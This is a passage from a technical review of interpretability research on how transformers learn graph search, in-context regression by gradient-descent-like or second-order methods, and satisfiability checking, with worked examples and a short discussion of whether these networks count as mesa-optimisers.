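1. They changed each attention weight that feeds the answer in the last layer, first to zero and then to a large value, and kept those whose change noticeably lowered the answer's score. The large value matters because a head sometimes attends to every token except one, and it is the exception that carries the information.
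2. They repeated this in the earlier layers, keeping the weights that affected either the answer or the weights they had already kept.
3. For each of these, they renamed one vertex in the input at a time, or erased one position, to find out which parts of the input the weight depended on.
4. They kept only operations whose ingredients they could trace back to the input and whose results they could trace forward to the answer.

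In the resulting graphs, each vertex's position holds a set of other vertices that it can reach or that can reach it. At each layer, the head picks a vertex at the edge of each set and adds that vertex's own set, in parallel for all vertices. Saparov and colleagues call this *path merging*. Once the sets are large enough, the right move is to a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

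They examined 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. In the trained networks, almost every input had an unbroken series of merges that connected the whole path to the answer. An untrained network did not show this pattern, so the method does not find path merging everywhere. But the method discarded attention operations that fitted neither merging nor copying from vertices reachable from the start or goal. It therefore shows that path merging takes place, but not whether the network also does something else. The researchers allow that other algorithms or heuristics may contribute on some inputs.

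This is closer to search than backward chaining is, because the sets cover the wrong branches as well as the right one, and the test that separates them is whether a set contains the goal. But the network does not generate candidate paths and score them one by one.

### The same path by both algorithms

A path of eight edges, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, shows how the two algorithms differ. Suppose that both use their first layer to join the two ends of each edge, and that path merging always picks the most useful set.

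| After layer | Backward chaining: chain at the last position | Path merging: set held at A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | A, B |
| 2 | I, H | A to C |
| 3 | I to G | A to E |
| 4 | I to F | A to I |
| 5 | I to E | finished |
| 6 | I to D | |
| 7 | I to C | |
| 8 | I to B | |
| 9 | I to A | |

In the second layer, A takes in B's set, which holds B and C. In the third, it takes in the set at C, which by then reaches E, and in the fourth the set at E, which reaches I. Backward chaining adds one edge per layer, whereas path merging doubles the distance. For a path of $n$ edges, the first needs $n + 1$ layers and the second

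$$1 + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is nine layers against four here, and 17 against five for a path of 16 edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network could still follow the eight-edge path using its registers. After four layers, its last position holds the chain from I to F. If one register happened to start at F and another at C, they now hold the chains from F to C and from C to A, and the last two layers can attach one each. This is a kind of path merging, but the network cannot choose the registers' starting points to suit the goal.

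The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained fall well short of the ideal doubling. Many of their merges did not use the largest sets available. The researchers think this is because the networks had more layers than they needed for the training graphs, so training did not reward efficient merging. This would also explain why a six-layer network that trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond, although perfect doubling over six layers would reach 32.

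*Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to find shortest paths by comparing distances between its internal representations of edges, without tracing the path layer by layer.

### How the training graphs decide what a network learns

Saparov and colleagues trained networks of the same design on three kinds of graph. The first kind was random, with no special precautions. Random graphs usually need a lookahead of only one or two, and anything above six is extremely unlikely. A network trained on them did badly at larger lookaheads, even at five, which occurs in such graphs, but rarely. The second kind was star-shaped, with several arms running out from the start. A network trained on these did reasonably well on the third kind, but less well on random graphs.

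For the third kind, the *balanced* graphs, the researchers made every lookahead up to 20 equally common. They also added vertices and edges so that the network couldn't rely on easy clues, such as the start being the only vertex with no incoming edge. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. So the design and the learning method were adequate, and the choice of training examples determined whether a network learned to search.

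Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain part of this mathematically. Their networks have to say which pairs of nodes in a graph with two-way edges are connected. Let $M$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and also for each node paired with itself. An entry of $M^k$ is then positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges joins the two nodes. Ye and colleagues study a simplified attention layer that computes

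$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h W h^{\top})\,h,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $h$ holds the activations, $W$ holds the weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If $h$ already holds $M^d$ and $W$ leaves it unchanged, the result is proportional to $M^d M^d M^d = M^{3d}$. In other words, the layer finds pairs of nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap, which can be up to $2d$ edges apart, and then collects everything within $d$ edges of the second node.

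Each layer can therefore triple the distance, so $L$ layers can cover $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues also proved that no network of this type with non-negative weights can be correct on every graph beyond that distance. The eight-edge path would need only two layers, partly because the edges are already joined in the matrix. Trained networks with two and three layers were more than 99% accurate up to 9 and 27 edges respectively, but unreliable beyond those distances.

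A transformer with the capacity to find paths can fail to use it. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they almost never got a whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups in which every node is joined to every other, although no path in these graphs is longer than nine edges.

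The transformers had learned a shortcut: call two nodes connected if both have many neighbours. This usually works in random graphs, but it fails when a graph consists of two dense, separate groups, where every node has many neighbours but half the pairs are unconnected. The proof, which assumes non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike, shows how the training data determine whether the network learns the shortcut or the algorithm. When a graph contains connected nodes too far apart for the network to trace the path between them, only the shortcut can lower the loss on those pairs, so training strengthens it. When the network can trace the paths in most graphs, the shortcut's mistakes on unconnected nodes outweigh its benefits, and training removes it.

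Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with distances above nine edges from the training data. Ordinary two-layer transformers then generalised to the chains and did better on the dense groups too. Examples that are too easy also do harm. One-layer networks trained only on distances of up to two did not generalise to three, although they have the capacity to handle it. Harder training examples therefore improve generalisation until they exceed what the network can compute, and then they worsen it.

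### The failure on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, each from different random starting weights and on 236 million examples. Even with balanced data, fewer networks learned the task as the graphs grew, until almost none did. The researchers then kept the graphs at 31 vertices and enlarged the network. Bigger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but they learned the full task no faster.

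Letting the networks write out intermediate steps helped only partly. In one version, the network wrote out a depth-first search. Three layers were then enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. The paper concludes that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training, but says that much larger networks, a different order of training examples or a design that reuses its layers might succeed.

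That conclusion goes well beyond the experiments, which trained small networks from random weights on this task alone. The networks seem to have had trouble learning the algorithm. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause, since perfect doubling over eight layers would cover 128 edges, far more than the maximum lookahead of 20 in the 41-vertex graphs.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, distinguish finding an algorithm from running it. They used star-shaped graphs with arms of equal length and asked only for the first node on the correct arm. They trained each network on arms of a single length. A small transformer with eight layers learned the task for arms of three edges but not four. Fine-tuned versions of two much larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, succeeded on arms of up to five edges. GPT-5.4 succeeded on up to seven using examples in its prompt,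 with its written reasoning switched off. Seven is a lower bound because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing, which is a low threshold.

The large models could run the algorithm on longer arms than they could learn it from. Those trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight edges never did better than chance, but the best of those trained on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight edges.

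This helps reconcile the study with Saparov and colleagues' success at much greater lookaheads. Their balanced graphs mix easy and hard cases, and each extra step requires only one more round of the same computation, so a network can learn the method on the easy cases and then extend it to the hard ones. If every example needs six steps, a network that gets five right still does no better than guessing, and gradient descent gets little signal. The networks first learned to output an arbitrary neighbour of the centre, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs.

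When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the route backwards from the goal, the models learned to solve arms of 20 edges within 20 training updates. The limit on what a model can work out in one forward pass therefore doesn't show what it can do when it writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that, on an older test of graph problems, models trained to reason in writing did far better than an earlier language model that wrote out its steps.

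Large models can still fail on graph problems in long documents. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested models on real citations between scientific papers, asking, for instance, whether a chain of citations links two papers. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, models from the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 families did no better than guessing and mostly answered no. Tran and Saparov report no such collapse for the Gemini 3 models, so the failure may not come from the transformer architecture itself. The test also requires a model to pick the relevant facts out of a very long text, so it does not isolate search.

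### Proofs that training can find the algorithm

In experiments, some networks learn to search and others don't. Several recent papers try to prove when gradient descent will succeed, but so far the proofs require drastic simplifications.

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer a version of Brinkmann and colleagues' tree task in which the network writes out its steps. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, one parent at a time, and then writes the same path in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, while another detects that the path has reached the root and switches the direction. The result also holds for trees that were not in the training data. Each written node does the job of one layer in the six-layer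 network, so the transformer needs fewer layers.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that two layers are enough to write out a depth-first search efficiently on general graphs, where the search must back up because of dead ends and loops. The information a single layer would have to carry grows with the square of the number of nodes, but with two layers it grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. The first layer joins edges, much as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. In the second, one head raises the scores of neighbours that the search has not yet visited, and another raises the score of the node it came from. Gradient descent strengthens the first effect faster than the second, so the trained network goes forward whenever it can and otherwise backs up.

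The proof covers every graph of the given size, but it holds the first layer fixed and relies on carefully chosen training data and starting weights. It also applies only to the two-layer network. For deeper networks, which can look further ahead, the researchers constructed the weights by hand, and there is no proof that training would find them. The eight-edge path needs six layers by the formula in the first section, more than the four in the table, because the construction uses two layers to organise the input and one to choose the move.

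### Why predicting more than one token helps

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token given the correct preceding tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) described a problem this causes on star-shaped graphs. Only the first step out of the centre requires a choice, because each later node has a single outgoing edge. During training, a network given the correct previous node can follow that edge, so it gets nearly every token right without learning to look ahead. When it later has to generate the path itself, it has to guess the first step.

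*Multi-token prediction* trains a network with extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. After training, the network uses only its ordinary next-token output. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared this method with next-token training on star graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, however much data they used. Training the network to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

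The extra output seems to do more than block the shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested this with trees that branch at every step, so that following a single edge never works. Next-token training now made some progress, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that blocking the shortcut is not enough. They asked only for the first node, which also rules out the shortcut, and their small transformer still failed on arms of four edges.

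Huang and colleagues traced the remaining advantage to how the training signal reaches the first layer. Their theory uses a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest possible star. In one of their examples, the prompt gives the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, followed by the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The right answer is 6, then 0.

The network can find the 6 by working backwards from the goal. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. The last position, which contains the start, copies the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 copies the 6. In the second layer, the last position attends to the matching 0 in the edge list and retrieves the 6 stored there. The climb in Brinkmann and colleagues' network begins with the same two operations.

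Next-token training has trouble finding this solution because both layers have to be right before either is useful. At the start, the second layer has learned nothing and averages over all positions. The answer, 6, appears in the edge list, but the token just before the last position is the goal, never the answer. Gradient descent therefore trains the first layer to attend more to the edge list and less to the preceding token, the opposite of what the backward method requires.

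The extra output has to predict the token two steps ahead. That token is the goal, which is always just before the last position. In the simplified network, this output reads directly from the first layer, so the untrained second layer can't interfere. Gradient descent trains the first layer to copy the preceding token, and the second layer then only has to learn to match a node with its copy in the edge list.

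The proof is convincing, but it covers only one backward step. Xu and colleagues left out stars of exactly this size because the network can solve them without look-ahead, by returning the node next to the goal. The theory therefore explains how the first link of the chain forms, but the claim that longer chains form in the same way depends on experiments. Huang and colleagues did find similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on stars with five arms of five nodes.

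Other forms of multi-token training also solve the star task. Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an older language model, with their own variant and solved stars of several sizes on which ordinary training failed. However, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that several objectives of this kind made networks clearly worse at predicting the next token in stories.

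## Transformers that fit a model to their input by gradient descent

The path-finding networks follow connections spelled out in their prompts, but a transformer can also infer a rule that its prompt only illustrates. If a language model's prompt contains a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually give that word's translation. The model's weights don't change, so anything it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

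Learning from examples in the prompt is easier to study in regression, which means predicting one number from others, than in language. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ and a query $x_q$, and the network has to predict the matching $y_q$. In the simplest version $y = wx$, and every prompt has its own $w$, so the network has to estimate $w$ from the pairs instead of memorising one value.

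A statistician would choose the $w$ that minimises the squared errors on the pairs, and gradient descent is one way to find it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed that an attention layer can take one step of gradient descent on $w$, and then found that training produces layers that do so. Gradient descent during training adjusts the network's weights over many prompts, while the gradient descent inside the network adjusts an estimate of $w$ within a single prompt.

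### One attention layer as one step

The squared error on the pairs is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and its slope is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step of size $\eta$ from a starting value $w_0$ gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i.$$

Multiplying by the query gives the new prediction:

$$w_1 x_q = w_0 x_q + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,(x_i x_q).$$

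An attention head can compute this sum. At the query's position, it scores each pair by multiplying $x_i$ by $x_q$, then uses the score to weight the initial guess's error, $y_i - w_0 x_i$, which it reads from that pair. The match is exact only for *linear attention*, which uses the raw scores without a softmax. Each token also has to contain both $x_i$ and $y_i$. If the inputs are lists of numbers, the same derivation works with dot products.

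Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0, the step size is 0.1 and the query is 3. The slope is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10, so gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 1 and predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The attention head computes the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, multiplies the values 2 and 4 by these scores, and adds the results to get 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the same prediction, 3, without computing the weight.

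The right answer is 6, because $w$ is 2 and a single step covers only half the distance. A second layer can take another step. In the construction, each layer also updates the pairs by subtracting from every $y_i$ the part that the new weight explains, which here leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer computes 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and raises the prediction to 4.5, exactly as a second step of gradient descent would. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the errors in this paper instead of summing them, so they would need a step size of 0.2 to get these numbers.)

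### Trained weights against constructed weights

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training reaches them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs. Each input was ten numbers between −1 and 1, each output was one number without noise, and every prompt followed a new rule. They compared the trained layer with one whose weights they had set by hand, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers had the same error, made nearly the same predictions and responded almost identically to changes in the query.

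Different algorithms could agree this well on familiar inputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. The trained weights matched the construction except for a scale factor, which makes no difference because one part of the layer can grow while another shrinks to compensate. After correcting for this factor, they averaged each trained weight with its constructed counterpart. The averaged layer worked as well as either original, which would be unlikely if the two solved the task in different ways.

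They then tested the trained layer on inputs from a wider range than in training. A step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones, so gradient descent gets worse there, and the layer got worse to the same degree. Finally, they applied the layer 50 times in a row, damping each update, and its error fell at the same rate as gradient descent's.

This evidence is unusually good because it covers the model's weights, its successes and its failures. But it is limited to a single layer without the softmax, and a single softmax layer could not match even one step of gradient descent.

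Linear networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because any step small enough for the steep directions is too small for the shallow ones. The researchers could match the deeper networks with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

$$x \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\,x.$$

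Here $X$ holds the prompt's inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. The change shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so one step size suits all directions better. For a network that applied one layer twice, GD++ matched both the error and the weights. For a network with five different layers, it matched the error once the researchers had tuned ten numbers (a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer), but averaging the weights now made the network worse. The case for GD++ in that network therefore depends much more on its predictions than on its weights.

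### From regression prompts to sequences

These networks were trained only on regression problems, so it is less surprising that they learned a method for regression. Language models learn by predicting the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether this kind of training leads to the same method.

Their sequences consist of vectors. A matrix $W$, chosen at random for each sequence, turns every vector into the next, $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, with some noise added. A network that predicts well has to estimate $W$ from the sequence so far, and each pair of neighbouring vectors serves as an example. The squared error to minimise is

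$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the current estimate of $W$.

A single linear attention layer again learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly when each token already contained the current and previous vectors. In a six-layer version, the weights were so regular that the researchers could replace each head's 3,200 parameters with 16 with almost no loss of performance. They found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimisation method, so they turned to probes. With each layer, they could decode the next vector more accurately, as well as a version of the current vector corrected for the uneven variation of the inputs. This is consistent with an algorithm that reduces the error while making the problem easier to solve. When they wrote such an algorithm by hand and tuned it to predict as well as possible,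 rather than to imitate the network, its errors were almost the same as the network's.

They then trained standard transformers with seven softmax layers, in which each token held only one vector. The first layer learned to join the two vectors in each pair. After that layer, a probe at position 50 could recover vector 49 almost perfectly, but did much worse on earlier vectors. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network also begins by joining the two halves of each example at one position.

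The remaining layers behaved almost linearly. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. If the vectors were long enough, this hardly affected the error, except in the first layer. The result counts against a rival explanation, in which the network finds the most similar earlier vector and copies what came after it, because picking out a single vector would need the softmax. But a nearly linear layer could run many algorithms besides gradient descent. Most of the other evidence for the seven-layer networks comes from error curves and from probes, which cannot show that a network uses the information they detect.

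Stronger evidence comes from a mistake that the account predicts. The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, ordered $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ A network that treats every pair of neighbours as an example will learn from $x_1$ and $y_1$, but also from $y_1$ and $x_2$, which are unrelated. With $n$ real examples, it also gets $n - 1$ false ones. The networks' errors rose over the first few examples before falling, as did those of a standard least-squares program that used the same overlapping pairs. When the researchers trained a separator token to go between the examples, the networks did considerably better.

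Large language models also sometimes get worse over the first few examples in a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that false pairs are one cause, but they showed this only in their small networks.

### When training provably finds one step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training can reach the one-step algorithm on sequences of this kind. They studied one linear layer on sequences without noise, where the matrix $W$ multiplies each coordinate by its own factor of size one. Training converges to one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the first vector are independent, vary in the same way and average zero. The exact condition is somewhat broader. It keeps the training gradient at zero for all the weights that would mix different coordinates, so these weights start at zero and stay there.

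They also examined a case outside this condition, in which every sequence begins with the same vector. Training still produces the one-step algorithm in this case if they restrict the form of the weights. They proved that without this restriction, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

Even a layer that learns the algorithm may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues proved that it cannot recover the sequences when the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the usual choice in such experiments. A one-dimensional case shows why. All the numbers in a sequence have the same size, because $W$ has size one. The estimate of $W$ after one step grows with the square of that size, but the layer uses the same step size for every sequence. A step size that is right for a sequence of 1s and −1s is therefore four times too large for a sequence of 2s and −2s.

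More steps of gradient descent would help. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that apply one linear layer repeatedly to a regression prompt. They proved that the best such network performs *preconditioned* gradient descent, which multiplies each step by a fixed matrix to correct for the typical spread of the inputs. They also proved that training approaches this solution when the inputs are equally spread in all directions and the weights have a restricted form. The theorem about the best network requires very long prompts, about 655 million examples for two rounds and inputs of ten numbers, although this requirement reflects the method of proof more than the networks.

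### Newton's method and exact solutions

Gradient descent is not the only way to fit a line. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{10}{5} = 2.$$

Attention layers multiply and add easily but have no simple way to divide. Gradient descent avoids the division by taking many small steps. *Iterative Newton*, a faster method, estimates the reciprocal of 5 by repeatedly replacing an estimate $m$ with $2m - 5m^2$. If $m$ starts at 0.1, the two methods predict the following values for the query 3:

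| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at every step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer, so an error of 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. It is a *second-order* method, meaning it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

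Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that ordinary transformers learn something like Newton's method. They trained a 12-layer network with softmax attention on prompts with up to 40 examples, each with 20 input numbers. They then fitted a new output head to each layer to get a prediction from it, and found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent best matched that layer's errors. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same progress, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of its steps.

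They also tested inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in some directions than in others. On these inputs, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out. The network still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had when the variance was equal in all directions.

This effectively rules out one plain gradient step per layer in these networks, but it does not establish that they use Newton's method. Another second-order method, BFGS, fitted about equally well, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". They proved that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and needs eight extra layers. With 12 layers it would complete only four iterations, so the trained network must be doing something else. All their evidence about the trained network comes from its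 predictions, whereas von Oswald and colleagues found the algorithm in the weights for one layer.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that converges as fast as Newton's method. For deep networks, the disagreement is now largely about which corrections still count as gradient descent. Theorists have extended both accounts to logistic regression, which predicts categories. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does this for second-order methods, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) does it for a form of gradient descent.

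A transformer can also do the division directly. Layer normalisation, a standard component, rescales a vector to a fixed size. If one entry of the vector is much larger than the others, this amounts to dividing the others by it. In July 2026, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, used this to build a two-layer transformer that fits a line by the textbook formula,

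$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(x_q - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. The first layer computes the averages and the second divides $C$ by $V$. For the example above, this gives 3 + (0.5/0.25) × (3 − 1.5) = 6, with no repeated steps.

Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this design from different random starts and checked whether the normalisation's divisor correlated with $V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably solved the problem in another way.

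A November version, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), keeps the query from interfering with the averages. Again, two of the ten networks had correlations above 0.9, but this time one of them was also the most accurate. On closer analysis, its output consisted almost entirely of the formula's three terms, in the right proportions. Its average squared error was 0.000058, compared with 0.043 after one step of gradient descent with the best step size and 0.000061 after four. Two plain steps would therefore hardly have matched it.

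Hagiwara trained the networks to reproduce the least-squares answer itself, which may favour an exact solution, and analysed only one network from each set in detail. The differences between runs are more informative than the single good match, because networks with the same design and the same kind of training data ended up with different internal methods. Finding gradient descent or the exact formula in one network therefore does not show that another network uses it.

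### Whether large language models do this

Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn from examples in a similar way, but expected their account to cover only part of a complicated process. Dai and colleagues went further and argued that a large language model in effect fine-tunes itself when it reads examples.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this work confuses two claims. The constructions prove that some set of weights makes a transformer run gradient descent, but not that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The regression experiments provide little evidence for the second claim, because the researchers trained and tested their networks on the same task.

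Shen and colleagues also compared the one-step construction with real models. At LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero values. This argument is weaker than it looks because the construction fixes only the product of the two matrices, and two matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

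Their argument about the order of examples is better. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often change their answers when the order changes. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time. That answers the objection for one version of the hypothesis, but not for the version that von Oswald and colleagues found in their one-layer network, which adds up all the examples at once.

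Shen and colleagues compared giving LLaMA-7B examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the effect of a prompt as an implicit change to the weights. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that when a prompt contains earlier attempts with their scores, attention can weight the attempts much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a proof that transformers can run gradient descent to predict sequences with hidden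 states. This result again concerns what transformers can compute.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests a pretrained model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by comparing its errors on regression problems with those of one gradient step and GD++. But as Hagiwara's networks show, similar errors would not prove that the model uses the same algorithm, so this kind of test can rule out gradient descent more easily than confirm it.

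### What kind of optimiser this is

Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimisers, and the term is reasonable for the deeper ones. These improve an estimate layer by layer, moving it closer to the minimum of a specific objective, the squared error on the examples in the prompt.

The one-layer network is a doubtful case. Starting from a weight of zero, its prediction is

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q),$$

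which is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that the two are the same computation. The layer does not calculate the error, compare two values of $w$ or check whether its step helped. On Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, it is hard to say where the search takes place. The exact formula is an even clearer case, since it arrives at the minimum without trying anything else on the way.

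Even the deeper networks optimise something quite different from what people worried about mesa-optimisers usually have in mind. The network adjusts an estimate to fit the examples, outputs a prediction and starts afresh with the next prompt. It takes no actions and has no preference about what the examples should be. A network that chooses moves to bring about some state of the world would be much closer to the original concern, and the Sokoban network is the main candidate.

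But the regression networks do show one part of that concern on a small scale. The sequence-trained networks minimise the error in predicting every vector from the one before, which is exactly what their training task requires. On a regression prompt, this objective is slightly wrong because half of the neighbouring pairs are meaningless. The networks keep the same inner objective and fit those pairs anyway, which makes their predictions worse.

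## Constraint puzzles: satisfiability, Sudoku and Countdown

The regression networks can approach an answer gradually, because a slightly better weight gives a slightly smaller error. A series of small improvements may not solve a constraint puzzle such as Sudoku, because a filled grid can break only one or two rules and still have wrong digits in dozens of cells.

In the simplest puzzles of this kind, the solver only has to choose truth values. Suppose *a* and *b* can each be true or false, and three *clauses* must all hold: "*a* or *b*", "not *a*, or *b*" and "*a*, or not *b*". There are four assignments to check:

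| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | not *a*, or *b* | *a*, or not *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | holds | holds | holds |
| true | false | holds | fails | holds |
| false | true | holds | holds | fails |
| false | false | fails | holds | holds |

The first assignment makes all three clauses true, so the formula is *satisfiable*. Adding a fourth clause, "not *a*, or not *b*", would rule out that assignment too and make the formula unsatisfiable.

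Deduction gives the same answer without the table. If *a* is false, the first clause requires *b* to be true and the third requires it to be false, which is impossible. So *a* is true, and the second clause then requires *b* to be true.

The table doubles with every extra variable, from 32 rows for five variables to about a million for twenty. The work of deduction grows much more slowly if every clause has only two parts, as in 2-SAT. Each clause "*p* or *q*" then gives two implications, which can be drawn as arrows from "not *p*" to *q* and from "not *q*" to *p*. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, the arrows lead from "true" to "false" and back. A network could therefore solve large 2-SAT problems by path-finding, provided it represented the arrows and what follows from them. In 3-SAT, where clauses have three parts, making one part false still leaves a choice between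 the other two, so a solver may have to guess and later undo the guess.

### A transformer that tests every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables are satisfiable. The model correctly classified 99.76% of new formulas.

The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, the attention head attends mainly to that position and the one before it, so the second variable's position then holds the whole clause.

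The second layer collects the clauses at the last position, where 34 of its 512 neurons perform nearly all the remaining computation. Each activates when any of certain assignments satisfies the formula. For example, a neuron might activate if the formula holds with the first, second and fifth variables true and the other two false, or with one of a few other assignments. All 34 neurons raise the score for "satisfiable", and one strongly active neuron is enough to produce that answer.

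The network is therefore using the table method. Its weights fix the assignments in advance and it tests them in parallel, so no result affects which others it tests. This is enumeration, and the only part of search it includes is checking candidates against a criterion. The network doesn't generate the candidates, and it doesn't choose among them because it only outputs whether a solution exists. Enumeration is enough for at most 32 assignments, but 512 neurons could hardly cover the roughly one million assignments of twenty variables.

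Palumbo and colleagues used this network to propose four axioms for judging such explanations. An explanation consists of a short program with the same stages as the network, plus rules for translating between the program's values and the network's activations. Two axioms require the program's intermediate values to match the network's. The other two require the network to give the same answer when the program's values replace its own activations. Each requirement applies both to single stages and to the program run from the start, because small errors in each stage can add up.

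Causal scrubbing compares only the final outputs, which can hide mistakes about the intermediate steps. Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. The error rates, as shares of all formulas, were at most:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
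|---|---|---|
| Description gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes when the description replaces the neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

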